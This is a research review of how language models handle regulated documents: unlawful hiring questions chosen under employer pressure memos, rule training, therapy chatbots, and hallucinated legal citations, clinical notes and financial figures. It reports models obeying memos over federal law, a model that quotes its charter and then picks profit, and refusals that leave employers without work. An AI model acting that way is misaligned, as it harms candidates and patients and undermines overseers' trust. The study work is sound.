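Output matched the schema much less often as the prompt grew. The success rate was 98% when the prompt contained the text of the regulation, 60% when it added extraction rules and a list of mandatory data, and 5% when it contained annotated law, background on the format and the full template. Prompt length may not be the only cause, because the fullest prompt also encouraged longer outputs and the researchers capped every output at 32,000 tokens. A file cut off by that cap would be unreadable. Software that blocks badly formed output as the model writes can prevent some of these errors, but it would not add a missing storage limit to an impact assessment.

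### When a request conflicts with the law

In the impact-assessment study, nobody asked the models to do anything improper, but people at work often make such requests. *HireWatch* (Nghiem, Kostylew and Kolt, 2026), the most thorough experiment on why models break rules, tested how models behave when an employer's instructions conflict with US employment law.

The researchers compiled 200 interview questions, 50 of them unlawful and 150 lawful. The unlawful questions, based on federal statutes, regulations and official guidance, cover disability, religion, sex and marital status, national origin, genetic information, pregnancy, race and color. Nine licensed attorneys reviewed the labels and agreed with 97.7% of the lawful labels and 86.7% of the unlawful ones. Most disagreements concerned questions whose legality depends on context or intent.

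Each of 18 models then played a hiring manager at a company with 50 employees and chose 25 questions for an interview. The test had seven levels of context. At the first level, the model saw only a job title, such as construction painter. The second level added six typical duties, and the third added working conditions, such as heavy lifting or compulsory weekend shifts. Each of the other four levels kept all of this and added one memo:

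- **Hiring manager.** The manager wants to look beyond the résumé, at matters such as the candidate's home life and health.
- **Senior operations.** An executive acknowledges the hiring guidelines but asks for a fuller assessment because the last hire went badly.
- **Company policy.** A numbered policy requires an assessment of health, family obligations, availability on religious holidays and cultural fit.
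- **Insurance.** The insurer requires information about existing conditions and family medical history.

At every level, the researchers also varied the legal reminder: none, one sentence telling the model to comply with federal employment law, a paragraph that named the main statutes and listed the protected characteristics, or that paragraph followed by about 1,700 tokens of legal text. With 20 jobs and five repetitions of each combination, the main experiment had 50,400 trials. A second round with more random sampling doubled the total.

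Without a memo or a reminder, at most 6.6% of any model's choices were unlawful. But one unlawful question is enough to cause a breach, and at that rate a list of 25 questions contains 1.65 unlawful ones on average.

All four memos raised the share of unlawful questions the models chose, and the policy and insurance memos raised it most. Under those two, the share exceeded 40% for the worst models. Random selection would have given 25%, so the memos steered these models towards unlawful questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose no unlawful questions when it saw only the job and its duties, but under the policy memo 63.4% of its choices were unlawful, or about 16 questions out of 25.

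Across the 18 models, good behavior without pressure did not reliably predict good behavior under pressure. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing a model based on a trial run. For example, a personnel department that tried Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary job descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

The memos generally had less effect on newer models. Under the insurance memo, the unlawful share was 41.7% for GPT-4o-mini, 28.6% for GPT-4.1-mini, 2.9% for GPT-5.4-mini and 0.6% for GPT-5.4. Anthropic's and Mistral's models broadly followed the same pattern, and Claude Opus 4.7's unlawful share stayed close to zero throughout. Within a generation, a model's size was a less useful predictor of its results. The researchers ran the models in March and April 2026, so the results don't cover today's leading models, which may well do better.

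Models chose unlawful questions more often when the questions sounded relevant to the job. Under the memos, "What are your childcare arrangements?" appeared in 12.9% of trials and "How many children do you have?" in 4.9%. A question about religious holidays appeared four times as often as one about religious affiliation. A human reviewer might also find unlawful questions harder to spot when they sound job-related.

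Nghiem and colleagues gave the same task to human resources professionals. Among those who passed two attention checks, 1.2% of choices were unlawful when they saw only the job and its duties, and 11.6% when they also saw the policy memo. Pressure therefore affects people too, but under the same memo nine of the 18 models made unlawful choices more often than the humans did, and six of those nine did so more than 20% of the time.

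### What legal reminders achieve

The reminders reduced the unlawful share most where it had been highest. The table shows the median reduction across the 18 models, in percentage points.

| Memo | One sentence | Paragraph naming the laws | Paragraph plus legal text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring manager | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Senior operations | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Company policy | 5.7 | 10.6 | 10.9 |
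| Insurance | 5.6 | 7.5 | 6.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro improved most. Its unlawful share, averaged over the four memos, fell from 36.9% to 1.2% when it was given the paragraph naming the laws. This improvement is hard to explain if the model didn't know the law. The paragraph did supply some information by listing the protected characteristics, but the long legal extracts then made almost no further difference. The researchers infer that models may already have the necessary legal knowledge, and that the instruction to comply makes them apply it.

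The results for impact assessments fit this reading. In both studies, a short, specific statement of what to do worked at least about as well as the text of the law. Long extracts may even make models follow other instructions less reliably. Mistral Small returned exactly 25 questions, as instructed, in 95% of trials without a reminder but in only 84% with the full legal text. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, improved from 96% to 100%, so this is weak evidence for the theory that long prompts cause models to lose track of requirements.

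Reminders also helped people. The paragraph naming the laws cut the unlawful share under the policy memo from 11.6% to 1.9% among the attentive professionals. Among all respondents, including those who failed the attention checks, the share fell only from 12.0% to 6.8%, so a reminder evidently does less for people who are skimming.

The main experiment switched reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so the researchers ran a smaller test of whether more reasoning would help models notice the conflict. It covered three models, with reasoning on and no legal reminder. Under the policy memo, Gemini 2.5 Pro's unlawful share rose from 63% to 80% at a low reasoning setting and to 71% at a high one. Qwen3 235B's rose from 20% to 35% at both settings. These two models seem to have followed the memo more thoroughly with reasoning on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's share did not change by a statistically significant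 amount, and the model sometimes refused the task on the grounds that the policy would break federal law.

One of the experiment's two main limits is that the models selected questions from a list instead of writing them, which makes scoring reliable but differs from ordinary drafting. In a small pilot, four models wrote their own questions, and other models judged whether the questions were lawful. For three of the four, the share of unlawful questions rose from about 1% or less without a memo to between 6% and 11% with the policy memo. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 73% of the requests that contained the memo. The pilot suggests that the effect isn't limited to selecting from a list, although its numbers depend on the accuracy of the judging models.

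The scoring also counted a refusal as zero unlawful questions. Refusing is legally safe but leaves the employer without an interview plan, so a low share of unlawful questions doesn't always mean that a model did the job well. Sonnet 4.6's average share without a reminder was 2.47%, but it fell to 0.10% when the researchers excluded answers that didn't contain exactly 25 questions. The software may have counted some questions that the model listed only to reject.

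### Training on the text of the rules

A reminder works only if someone includes it, so developers have tried to build rules into the model. In earlier methods, people or other models judged sample answers against written rules, and the trained model learned from those judgments without seeing the rules. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* described a more direct method, which teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. Imperial and colleagues considered this evidence strong enough to place OpenAI's o1 and o3, and only those models, in the "Advanced" category of their compliance scale, which is for models equal to human experts.

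OpenAI has since published broader results. Its Model Spec, a long public document on how its models should behave, covers honesty, style and conflicting instructions as well as safety. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short test conversations covering 225 of the Spec's clauses. In one, a developer has instructed the model to reply only with a single haiku and the user asks for three to choose from, so the compliant answer is one haiku.

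GPT-4o followed the rule under test in 72% of the conversations, o3 in 80%, GPT-5 Instant in 82% and GPT-5 Thinking in 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 84% and 87%. OpenAI's models have improved since GPT-4o, but even the best one broke the rule in about one conversation in nine, although the conversations were simple, everyday ones in which no one tried to trick the model.

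These scores don't isolate the effect of training on rules, because the models differ in many other ways. Guo and Wolfe point out that the Model Spec has changed since the older models were trained, which puts those models at a disadvantage. The grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which also got the highest score. Researchers checked the scoring instructions against human labels, but a model grading its own answers may still miss the same problems it missed when writing them.

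The "Thinking" models, which reason at length, generally scored higher than the "Instant" models from about the same time. Under the policy memo, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3 did worse with reasoning. One possible explanation is that reasoning helps when a developer has trained the model to reason about the relevant rule. OpenAI trains its models on its own rules. Reasoning may help less when a hiring policy conflicts with federal law, because the policy is in the prompt and the law may not be.

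A more controlled experiment gives less encouraging results. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a set of rules, after pretraining but before the models learned to act as assistants. The setting was fictional, so the rules couldn't have appeared in their earlier training data. Each model had to choose one of five ships for a trade route, either by following a charter with seven clauses or by picking the most profitable option. In a final stage, the researchers trained the models on worked examples of the task.

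The models thoroughly learned the five charter clauses that those examples demonstrated, whether or not they had read the documents. The other two clauses appeared only in the documents. GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, followed them 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a version that had never read about the charter. For a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Reading about a rule helped, but much less than seeing examples of people or models obeying it. The benefit was smaller still when the documents only described the two clauses instead of showing them in action.

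The effect was also fragile. In another version, the worked examples were ambiguous because the charter and the profit motive always led to the same choice. After this training, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones that put profit first, the rate fell to 13%.

In conversation, the two versions were nearly indistinguishable. Both knew the charter's clauses and endorsed the charter about equally often. In a related test, a model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose profit anyway. An organisation therefore can't establish that a model will follow a rule by asking the model whether it knows or agrees with the rule.

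The setting was artificial, and Baines and colleagues say their methods may not match what leading companies do privately. Deliberative alignment also differs from their method because it trains the model to reason about the rules when it answers. Even so, the experiment suggests that training is most dependable for rules the developer has demonstrated. This is a problem for regulated documents because no developer can demonstrate every hospital policy and local court rule.

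OpenAI has moved towards teaching models principles. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganises the company's Model Spec around five values, including honesty and harm minimisation, so that models can use judgment in cases the instructions don't cover. *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and said it was exploring new training methods. It is not yet clear whether principles will carry over to new cases better than individual clauses did in the charter experiment.

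### Imitation and professional ethics

The charter experiment is also relevant to imitation, because a few contrary examples outweighed a large body of text about the rule. Ordinary training text probably has a similar imbalance. It contains many consent forms and lists of interview questions but comparatively few explanations of what the law requires of them. If a common type of document often has the same defect, a model that predicts typical text will tend to reproduce that defect. The popularity of the childcare question in HireWatch is consistent with this, since the question resembles many ordinary interview questions. But the question also fits the demands in the memos, and the researchers say the cause needs closer study.

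Professional ethics provides another possible example. *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (Iftikhar, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots prompted to use cognitive behavioral therapy, a structured treatment that helps people re-examine unhelpful thoughts. Over 18 months, seven trained peer counselors took the client's role in 110 sessions with the chatbots and kept refining the prompts. Three licensed psychologists then reviewed 27 simulated sessions based on real transcripts.

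The researchers identified 15 kinds of ethical violation and related them to professional codes such as that of the American Psychological Association. Many didn't involve false statements. In one simulated session, a client said she felt her father wished she had never been born, and the chatbot reinforced the belief when a therapist would have helped her question it. In another, the chatbot told a lonely and depressed client that it couldn't help and that she should talk to a professional or someone she trusted. That advice isn't false, but the psychologist who reviewed it judged it unethical because it repeated the rejection the client had described and gave no crisis line or other immediate resource. The association's code requires practitioners to recognise the limits of their competence and refer people properly.

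The psychologists also complained that the chatbots gave generic advice. One said the chatbot reduced a client's experience to rote definitions from self-help books, and the researchers found that the models relied too heavily on publicly available therapy scripts. The researchers suggest that training data dominated by Western text may partly explain why the chatbots answered a client worried about her family role with advice about independence and personal boundaries.

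This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study didn't test it. Its purpose was to identify kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how often they occur or whether human counselors given the same transcripts would do better. It also used old models, ranging from GPT-3 to GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.2. A newer evaluation, *When Support Crosses the Line* (2026), builds test scenarios from Chinese professional codes and separately checks whether a model chooses the right course, such as counseling or referral, and whether it correctly states the authority for its advice. To establish that imitation causes such failures, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on text with more or fewer defective examples.

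## How often do models get the law wrong?

*Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), the first large test of language models on American case law, found very high error rates. The study asked four models from 2023 (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2) more than 800,000 questions about real federal cases, with no documents to consult. The results broadly confirmed that models know famous cases better than obscure ones, as we would expect if they hallucinate most about facts that rarely appear in their training text.

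### Early models and American cases

The researchers drew 5,000 cases from each level of the federal courts: the Supreme Court, the appeals courts below it, and the district courts, where trials take place. They tested the models on 14 tasks. For some, the models had to give basic facts, such as whether a case existed or who wrote the opinion. For others, they had to give a quotation, the outcome of an appeal, or the central holding, which is the legal rule that later courts take from the case.

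The researchers could check the answers for nine of the tasks against existing records. On these tasks, GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. The other five tasks had no such records, so the researchers asked each question twice and had GPT-4 check whether the answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one was false. This method gives only a minimum rate because it misses mistakes that a model repeats.

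The table shows GPT-4's hallucination rates on four of the tasks. The figures for holdings are minimums.

| Question | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court decided the case? | 0% | 49% | 83% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 96% | 92% |
| What is the citation? | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| What is the central holding? | 60% | 83% | 77% |

Across all the models and record-based tasks, hallucinations were rarest for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases, although GPT-4's citations followed the opposite pattern. The first row exaggerates the effect of obscurity because the question included the case's citation, which reveals the level of the court. The model therefore had one possible answer for a Supreme Court case, 13 for an appeals case and 94 for a district case.

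Comparisons among Supreme Court cases avoid this problem. Three of the four models hallucinated much less about the most prominent tenth of cases, measured by their place in the network of citations between cases. The models also did best on decisions from the 1950s and 1960s and worst on the oldest and newest. But prominence doesn't explain all the differences. Among the appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

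The way a question was asked could also greatly change the hallucination rate. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 for a quotation from an appeals case, the rate was 0%. When they added a few example questions and answers to the prompt, it rose to 100%. They didn't count refusals as hallucinations, so GPT-3.5 was probably refusing to answer until the examples led it to produce quotations.

False premises caused many errors too. The researchers asked about dissents by judges who had not dissented, and when the Supreme Court had overruled cases it had never overruled. GPT-4 accepted the false dissent 69% of the time for Supreme Court cases and 84% for appeals cases, and it supplied a year for the imaginary overruling 53% of the time. PaLM 2 accepted nearly every false premise. Llama 2 accepted very few, but often because it denied that a real case or judge existed.

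### Newer models and American cases

None of those four models is current, and short factual questions differ from the drafting that gets lawyers into trouble. Liu and colleagues tested drafting by reconstructing 92 prompts from court filings that contained hallucinated citations. They gave the prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. The documents the models produced contained more than 8,000 case citations, which the researchers looked up in two legal databases.

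About 25% of the citations from the GPT-3.5 models either matched no real case or gave the wrong name for one. The rate fell to 1.23% for a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o but was 6.57% for GPT-5.1. If errors are independent, a brief with ten citations would have a 12% chance of containing at least one error at GPT-4o's rate and a 49% chance at GPT-5.1's.

Liu and colleagues point out that newer models cite more cases per document, and less familiar ones. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of over 500 citations by other sources, while the median for GPT-4o's cases was as low as 105. Obscurity is unlikely to explain the later rise in error rates, because GPT-4o cited the widest range of cases and still had the lowest error rate. The rates are also minimums, because the researchers did not check whether the real cases supported the points they were cited for.

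Citing one particular case is harder for a model than drafting freely, when it can choose cases it knows well. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested whether models could recover, from memory, the specific authorities behind real court opinions. A lawyer who half-remembers a case and asks a chatbot for the reference is giving it a similar task. The rate of misleading answers was above 94% for every model except GPT-5-mini, which reached 89%. The models, which included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were better at judging whether a given citation was plausible. They are about a year old or more, so today's best models may perform differently.

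### Statutes and precedents

A model's error rate also depends on the kind of law it has to cite. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026) gave 21 questions from the exam's writing test to three models released in 2024 or 2025: GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3 Opus. Each question describes a long scenario and asks for a reasoned legal argument.

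A law graduate then checked every mention of a statute or a precedent (an earlier court decision) in the 189 answers. Of the 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were hallucinated, compared with 381 of the 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%). The difference fits the theory about rare facts, since a country's main legal codes probably appear in far more texts than most individual judgments.

These overall rates mostly reflect o3, which produced 60% of the mentions and 80% of the hallucinations. The researchers tried three prompts: the question alone, the question with example answers from other years, and the question with both those examples and the text of the relevant statutes. The table shows the share of all mentions of statutes and precedents combined that were hallucinated.

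| Model | Question alone | With example answers | With examples and statute text |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.7% | 30.8% | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o | 11.7% | 11.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.6% | 17.6% | 5.1% |

Adding the statutes helped Claude 3 Opus most, cutting its rate by more than two thirds. It also raised Claude's average exam score from 30 to 37 out of 100, while the other two models gained about one point each. A real user might see less benefit, because a legally trained researcher chose the right articles for the test.

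GPT-4o had low hallucination rates, but it also had the lowest exam scores of the three models with every prompt. When given only the question, it mentioned about five statutes or precedents per answer, compared with o3's 32.

The newest models have almost stopped inventing statutes, at least when answering questions about Thai law. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested 33 models on 500 problems based on decisions of three Thai courts, and checked every section of law the models cited against a collection of all Thai statutes, past and present. Working from memory, Claude Fable 5.1 cited 6,157 sections and invented none. Claude Fable 5.2 invented one of 4,940, and Gemini 4 Carbon three of 3,995. Some small open models did far worse, inventing up to 53% of the sections they cited.

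Fable 5.1 made no errors in 6,157 citations, so its true error rate on problems like these is probably below 0.05%. This is a large improvement, and cautious citing is unlikely to explain it, since the model cited about 12 sections per problem.

A model can also cite a section that exists but is the wrong one. The researchers scored how closely each model's citations matched the court's, with 1 meaning exactly the same sections. From memory, no model scored above about 0.60. Part of the gap may be harmless, since a model can cite a relevant section that the court did not need. The researchers also tested how well models apply the law by putting the court's own sections in the prompt. The commercial models then reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers.

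A model may also cite a real section but apply wording that was not in force when the dispute arose. Checking that the section exists would not reveal this error. Akarajaradwong and colleagues examined 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that about half cited law that a later act had amended or repealed.

The near-perfect record on statutes in the Thai results is only weak evidence about how often the same models invent precedents, because the three older models in the Japanese study were more than four times as likely to hallucinate a precedent as a statute. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should check whether a source supports the claim for the relevant place, date and stage of the proceedings, not just whether it exists.

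Test results may also overstate how reliable models are for people without lawyers. Lou and Shin (2026) point out in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* that in a typical legal test, experts have already selected the relevant facts and put them in order. People who represent themselves often leave out important facts, bury them in a long story, or start from a mistaken idea of the law. Starting from a mistaken idea amounts to asking a false-premise question, which GPT-4 handled badly in 2023.

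### What courts have recorded

The best-known incident is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which a Manhattan lawyer filed a brief written largely by ChatGPT. Stanford HAI's *Hallucinating Law* (2024) reports that the judge found the brief full of "bogus judicial decisions" and bogus quotations. Eight days before that ruling, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), the court in *Scott v. Federal National Mortgage Association* found several fake citations and quotations in a filing by a plaintiff without a lawyer and surmised that AI had generated them.

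Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. His public database had 149 cases in early June 2025 and 1,522 by about April 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026), an ABA Journal article of 23 November, gives the total as 2,334. The cases come from dozens of countries, but coverage of the United States is particularly strong because court information is easier to get there.

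Most of the people involved have no lawyer. Of the 50 newest decisions in the database in April 2026, 35 concerned people representing themselves and 15 concerned lawyers. According to Liu and colleagues, the share involving people without lawyers has risen every year. The documented cases also include judges' own orders, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026).

Self-represented people are also very common in court, so it would be wrong to conclude that they are more careless than lawyers. Lou and Shin cite estimates that at least one party has no lawyer in about three quarters of the 20 million cases filed in US state courts each year. The figure for federal civil cases between 2000 and 2019 was 27%.

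Charlotin also records what was wrong with each filing. Of the same 50 decisions, 42 involved something fabricated, usually a case. False quotations appeared in 15, and 23 involved misrepresented material, most often a real case that did not contain what the filer claimed. The counts overlap because many filings contained several kinds of error.

A lawyer can face serious consequences for AI errors even without citing an invented case. In *United States v. Farris*, decided on 3 April 2026, a federal appeals court disqualified a lawyer, denied payment for the work already done, and referred the matter to the bar. Charlotin's entry for the case lists one fabricated work of legal commentary and two false quotations from case law. The errors occurred even though the lawyer had used CoCounsel, a specialist AI tool from the legal publisher behind Westlaw.

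Three days earlier, a federal court in Alabama had decided *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, in which another lawyer had used CoCounsel. That lawyer's filing cited a fabricated case, misrepresented another, and relied on a third that was no longer good law. The last error is similar to the use of outdated statutes in the Thai study.

### Why the count is not an error rate

Nobody can calculate the error rate for court filings written with AI, because nobody knows how many there are. The number may be very large. In November 2026, Stanford HAI reported research by its senior fellow Daniel Ho on lawsuits filed that year in California's Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. More than a third of the civil suits, excluding debt collection, showed signs of AI use. These signs don't prove that AI was used, and the two counties may not be typical because much of the AI industry is based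 there.

The database total is a poor guide to how often AI-assisted filings contain hallucinations. Suppose that AI helped to write filings in only 1% of the 20 million state cases, or 200,000 a year. Charlotin's counts for 2026 total 1,390 worldwide by late November. Dividing 1,390 by 200,000 gives 0.7%, but this figure would measure how often courts record such errors. The share of AI-assisted filings that contain a hallucination could be many times higher.

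An error enters the database only if the opposing side or the court notices it, the judge discusses it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. He excludes mere allegations, with some exceptions at his discretion. These steps are much more likely to happen in some courts than in others. Of the 50 decisions from April 2026, 36 came from US federal courts and only ten from state courts, even though state courts handle the vast majority of American civil cases. Seven of those ten came from appeals courts. Hallucinated citations are probably not this rare in ordinary state trials, where many people have no lawyer and fewer decisions are easy to search.

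The mix of recorded errors is probably skewed for similar reasons. Anyone with a good legal database can check whether a case exists, but they have to read the case to find out whether it was described correctly. Fabrications may therefore make up most of the record partly because they are the easiest errors to catch.

The database may also include mistakes made without AI. Charlotin names the tool for only six of the 50 decisions, and marks AI use as "implied" for 38. Inferring AI use is usually reasonable, since people rarely invent a complete case with a plausible name and reference. But fabricated citations predate chatbots, and Liu and colleagues mention a 2009 federal decision that discussed one. Their checking software also found more than ten human citation errors in appeal briefs written between 2012 and 2021, including misspelled names and wrong volume numbers. A court that found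 the same errors today might suspect AI.

The trend is as hard to interpret as the total. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions, but the decline had already begun by the second quarter. Robert reports that Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks there are not that many cases "all things considered". But a few months earlier, Liu and colleagues had argued that the problem would not correct itself as models improved.

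Charlotin's explanation is plausible because models invented almost no statutes in the Thai test, and Liu and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5.1. But the number of recorded cases would also fall if models had stopped inventing cases and started misdescribing real ones, which courts are less likely to notice.

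## How often do errors occur in medical, financial and other regulated documents?

Court databases record only the errors that somebody noticed, and the total number of filings is unknown. Researchers who study medical and financial text can usually avoid this problem by checking every document in a chosen set. Their results still vary widely. Published hallucination rates for medical summaries range from 1.47% to 61.6%, according to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for such studies. Much of this variation is probably because researchers count different things.

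### Clinical notes

A doctor's note must record what the patient reported, what the doctor found and what should happen next, because other clinicians will act on it. Many doctors now use AI scribes, programs that listen to a consultation and draft the note for the doctor to correct and sign. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) explains that in Great Britain, a scribe that only summarises a consultation for a clinician to review is not a medical device. NHS England tells organisations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but it sets no standard for measuring that rate.

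The lowest figure in the published range comes from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4 wrote 450 notes from transcripts of simulated primary care consultations, using 18 prompts or workflows. Fifty doctors reviewed the notes, with two assigned to each. They marked a sentence in the note as hallucinated if the transcript did not support it, and a sentence in the transcript as omitted if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

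| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Average per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of hallucinations) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major hallucinations by more than three to one. A hospital that checked its notes only for invented content would have missed most of the major errors.

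About 43% of the hallucinations were fabrications, and 30% were negations, which contradicted what someone had said in the consultation. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of the note with instructions for colleagues and patients.

These rates are averages over good and bad set-ups. One set-up produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions in 25 notes, while another produced 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The GPT-4 version dates from 2023, and the researchers were testing prompts for their own company's product. They cite an earlier study in which notes written by people averaged one error and four omissions each, so GPT-4's averages were not obviously worse than a doctor's.

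Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, studied an AI scribe in use with real patients. At UC Davis Health in California, 31 physicians rated 356 drafts from their own clinics in July and August 2024. They found omissions in 18% of the notes and hallucinations in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe wrongly included something that came up in the visit or attributed it to the wrong person.

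The physicians also rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Recording a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's scored 2. Wrongly stating that the patient had diabetes scored 4, and leaving out a CT scan the doctor had discussed scored 5. 5.3% of the notes contained an error rated 4 or 5. Hallucinations were again more likely than omissions to be rated 4 or 5 (9 of 41 compared with 7 of 64).

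The omission figure is probably too low. The physicians had no transcript and judged from memory, usually a few hours after the visit, and a doctor who has forgotten a detail won't notice that it is missing.

Fox and colleagues tested three newer commercial scribes, which wrote 565 notes on 142 consultations that were recorded, simulated or written for the study. AI models searched the notes and proposed 13,678 possible errors. A filter removed the less important ones, and two models from different companies reviewed the rest, with instructions to reject any they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, in 177 notes (31.3%). One clinician upheld 20 of the 21 findings in one sample, and another upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

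Many of the errors occurred when products filled in missing information. Two products recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed it might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Another patient's name was inaudible, and the note recorded it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy drug. Leaving the field blank would have been correct in each case, so these are the same kind of failure as a chatbot's guess at an unfamiliar abbreviation.

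The scribes did not have access to patient records, which in some hospitals would supply names and other details. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

### Discharge notes and information for patients

Discharge instructions must contain whatever a patient needs for safe care after leaving hospital. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models* defines an omission as, roughly, a failure to include such information, but it gives no error rates because possible errors proved too difficult to label reliably.

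*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (2025) reports an audit of 50 drafts that found six omissions and one invention, in which the model described a splint and a dressing nobody had applied. The researchers compared the six cases with omissions to notes that six physicians had written by hand for the same cases. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physician had left out the same item as the model. The researchers infer that the missing items were not critical to safety. They may be right, but an omission that is common among physicians could still cause harm.

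Similar errors have appeared in text that explains medicine to patients. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes software that rewrites heart-scan reports in plain language. Reviewers scored the rewritten reports highly, but one report wrongly implied that the patient had been treated with a pacemaker.

Chatbots that answer patients' questions without a medical record to work from can also give outdated advice. *Comparative evaluation of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, and Doubao responses to patient questions* examined answers about bruised lungs. Of the deficiencies it found, 25% were hallucinations, including unsupported drug doses and references to guideline recommendations that don't exist, and 13.64% were outdated advice. Omissions were more common than hallucinations. Because these percentages are shares of deficiencies, they don't show how many answers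 contained a hallucination.

### Financial text

An investment memo must report a company's figures correctly, and a financial adviser must also recommend something suitable for the client. Researchers have tested accuracy much more thoroughly than suitability.

For *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026) had four AI systems write 1,440 memos on 30 public companies, using only official filings and related company documents. Software split the memos into 77,272 claims and compared each with the same documents. A claim counted as wrong only if the documents directly contradicted it. The table adds a calculation of how many memos would contain at least one wrong claim if errors were independent.

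| System | Claims per memo | Claims contradicted | Memos affected, if errors were independent | Memos affected, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 63.2 | 1.77% | 68% | 37% |
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43% | 40% |
| Qwen3.8-flash | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47% | 41% |

An error rate below 2% per claim therefore left roughly four memos in ten with at least one false statement. The last two columns also show that errors cluster within memos, as errors from a misread visit schedule would in a consent form. Clustering is strongest for Codex, which had the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of affected memos. Its affected memos contained three errors each on average, compared with about one and a half for the other systems.

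Most of the contradicted claims were wrong numbers, which made up 61% of Codex's errors and between 75% and 88% of the others'. Codex also made 132 false statements that a company had not disclosed a figure. In three sections of one memo on Home Depot, it described growth in comparable sales as "not disclosed", although the company had reported 0.8% in its earnings release. In a regulated document, a false claim of non-disclosure is arguably worse than leaving the figure out, because it wrongly suggests that the company withheld information.

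The true hallucination rate may be higher than the rate in the table. The software could not confirm or refute another 5% to 11% of the claims, and Luo and colleagues did not count these as errors. People who reviewed 200 of the contradicted claims agreed with the software on 94% of them. The researchers also checked claims that the software had marked as correct, but their paper has unfilled placeholders instead of the results, so it gives no estimate of how many errors the software missed.

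A model can also copy a figure correctly from the source and still misstate what it measures. In *Right Numbers, Wrong Questions*, Yadav, Devadiga and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about Indian mutual funds. In one test, they asked how much new money had flowed into a category of funds, and the data contained a single figure labelled "growth". GPT-4.1 reported it as the net inflow, but it was the change in the funds' total assets, which was 2.9 times the inflow.

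In the main test by Yadav and colleagues, three models gave wrong answers 96 times out of 126 when the data contained one ambiguously labelled figure that didn't answer the question. They gave only 7 wrong answers when the data included every relevant figure with a clear label. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol was wrong 38 times out of 126 with the ambiguous data, but mostly pointed out the problem or asked for clarification. The researchers designed the questions to provoke this failure, so the results don't show how often real investors encounter it.

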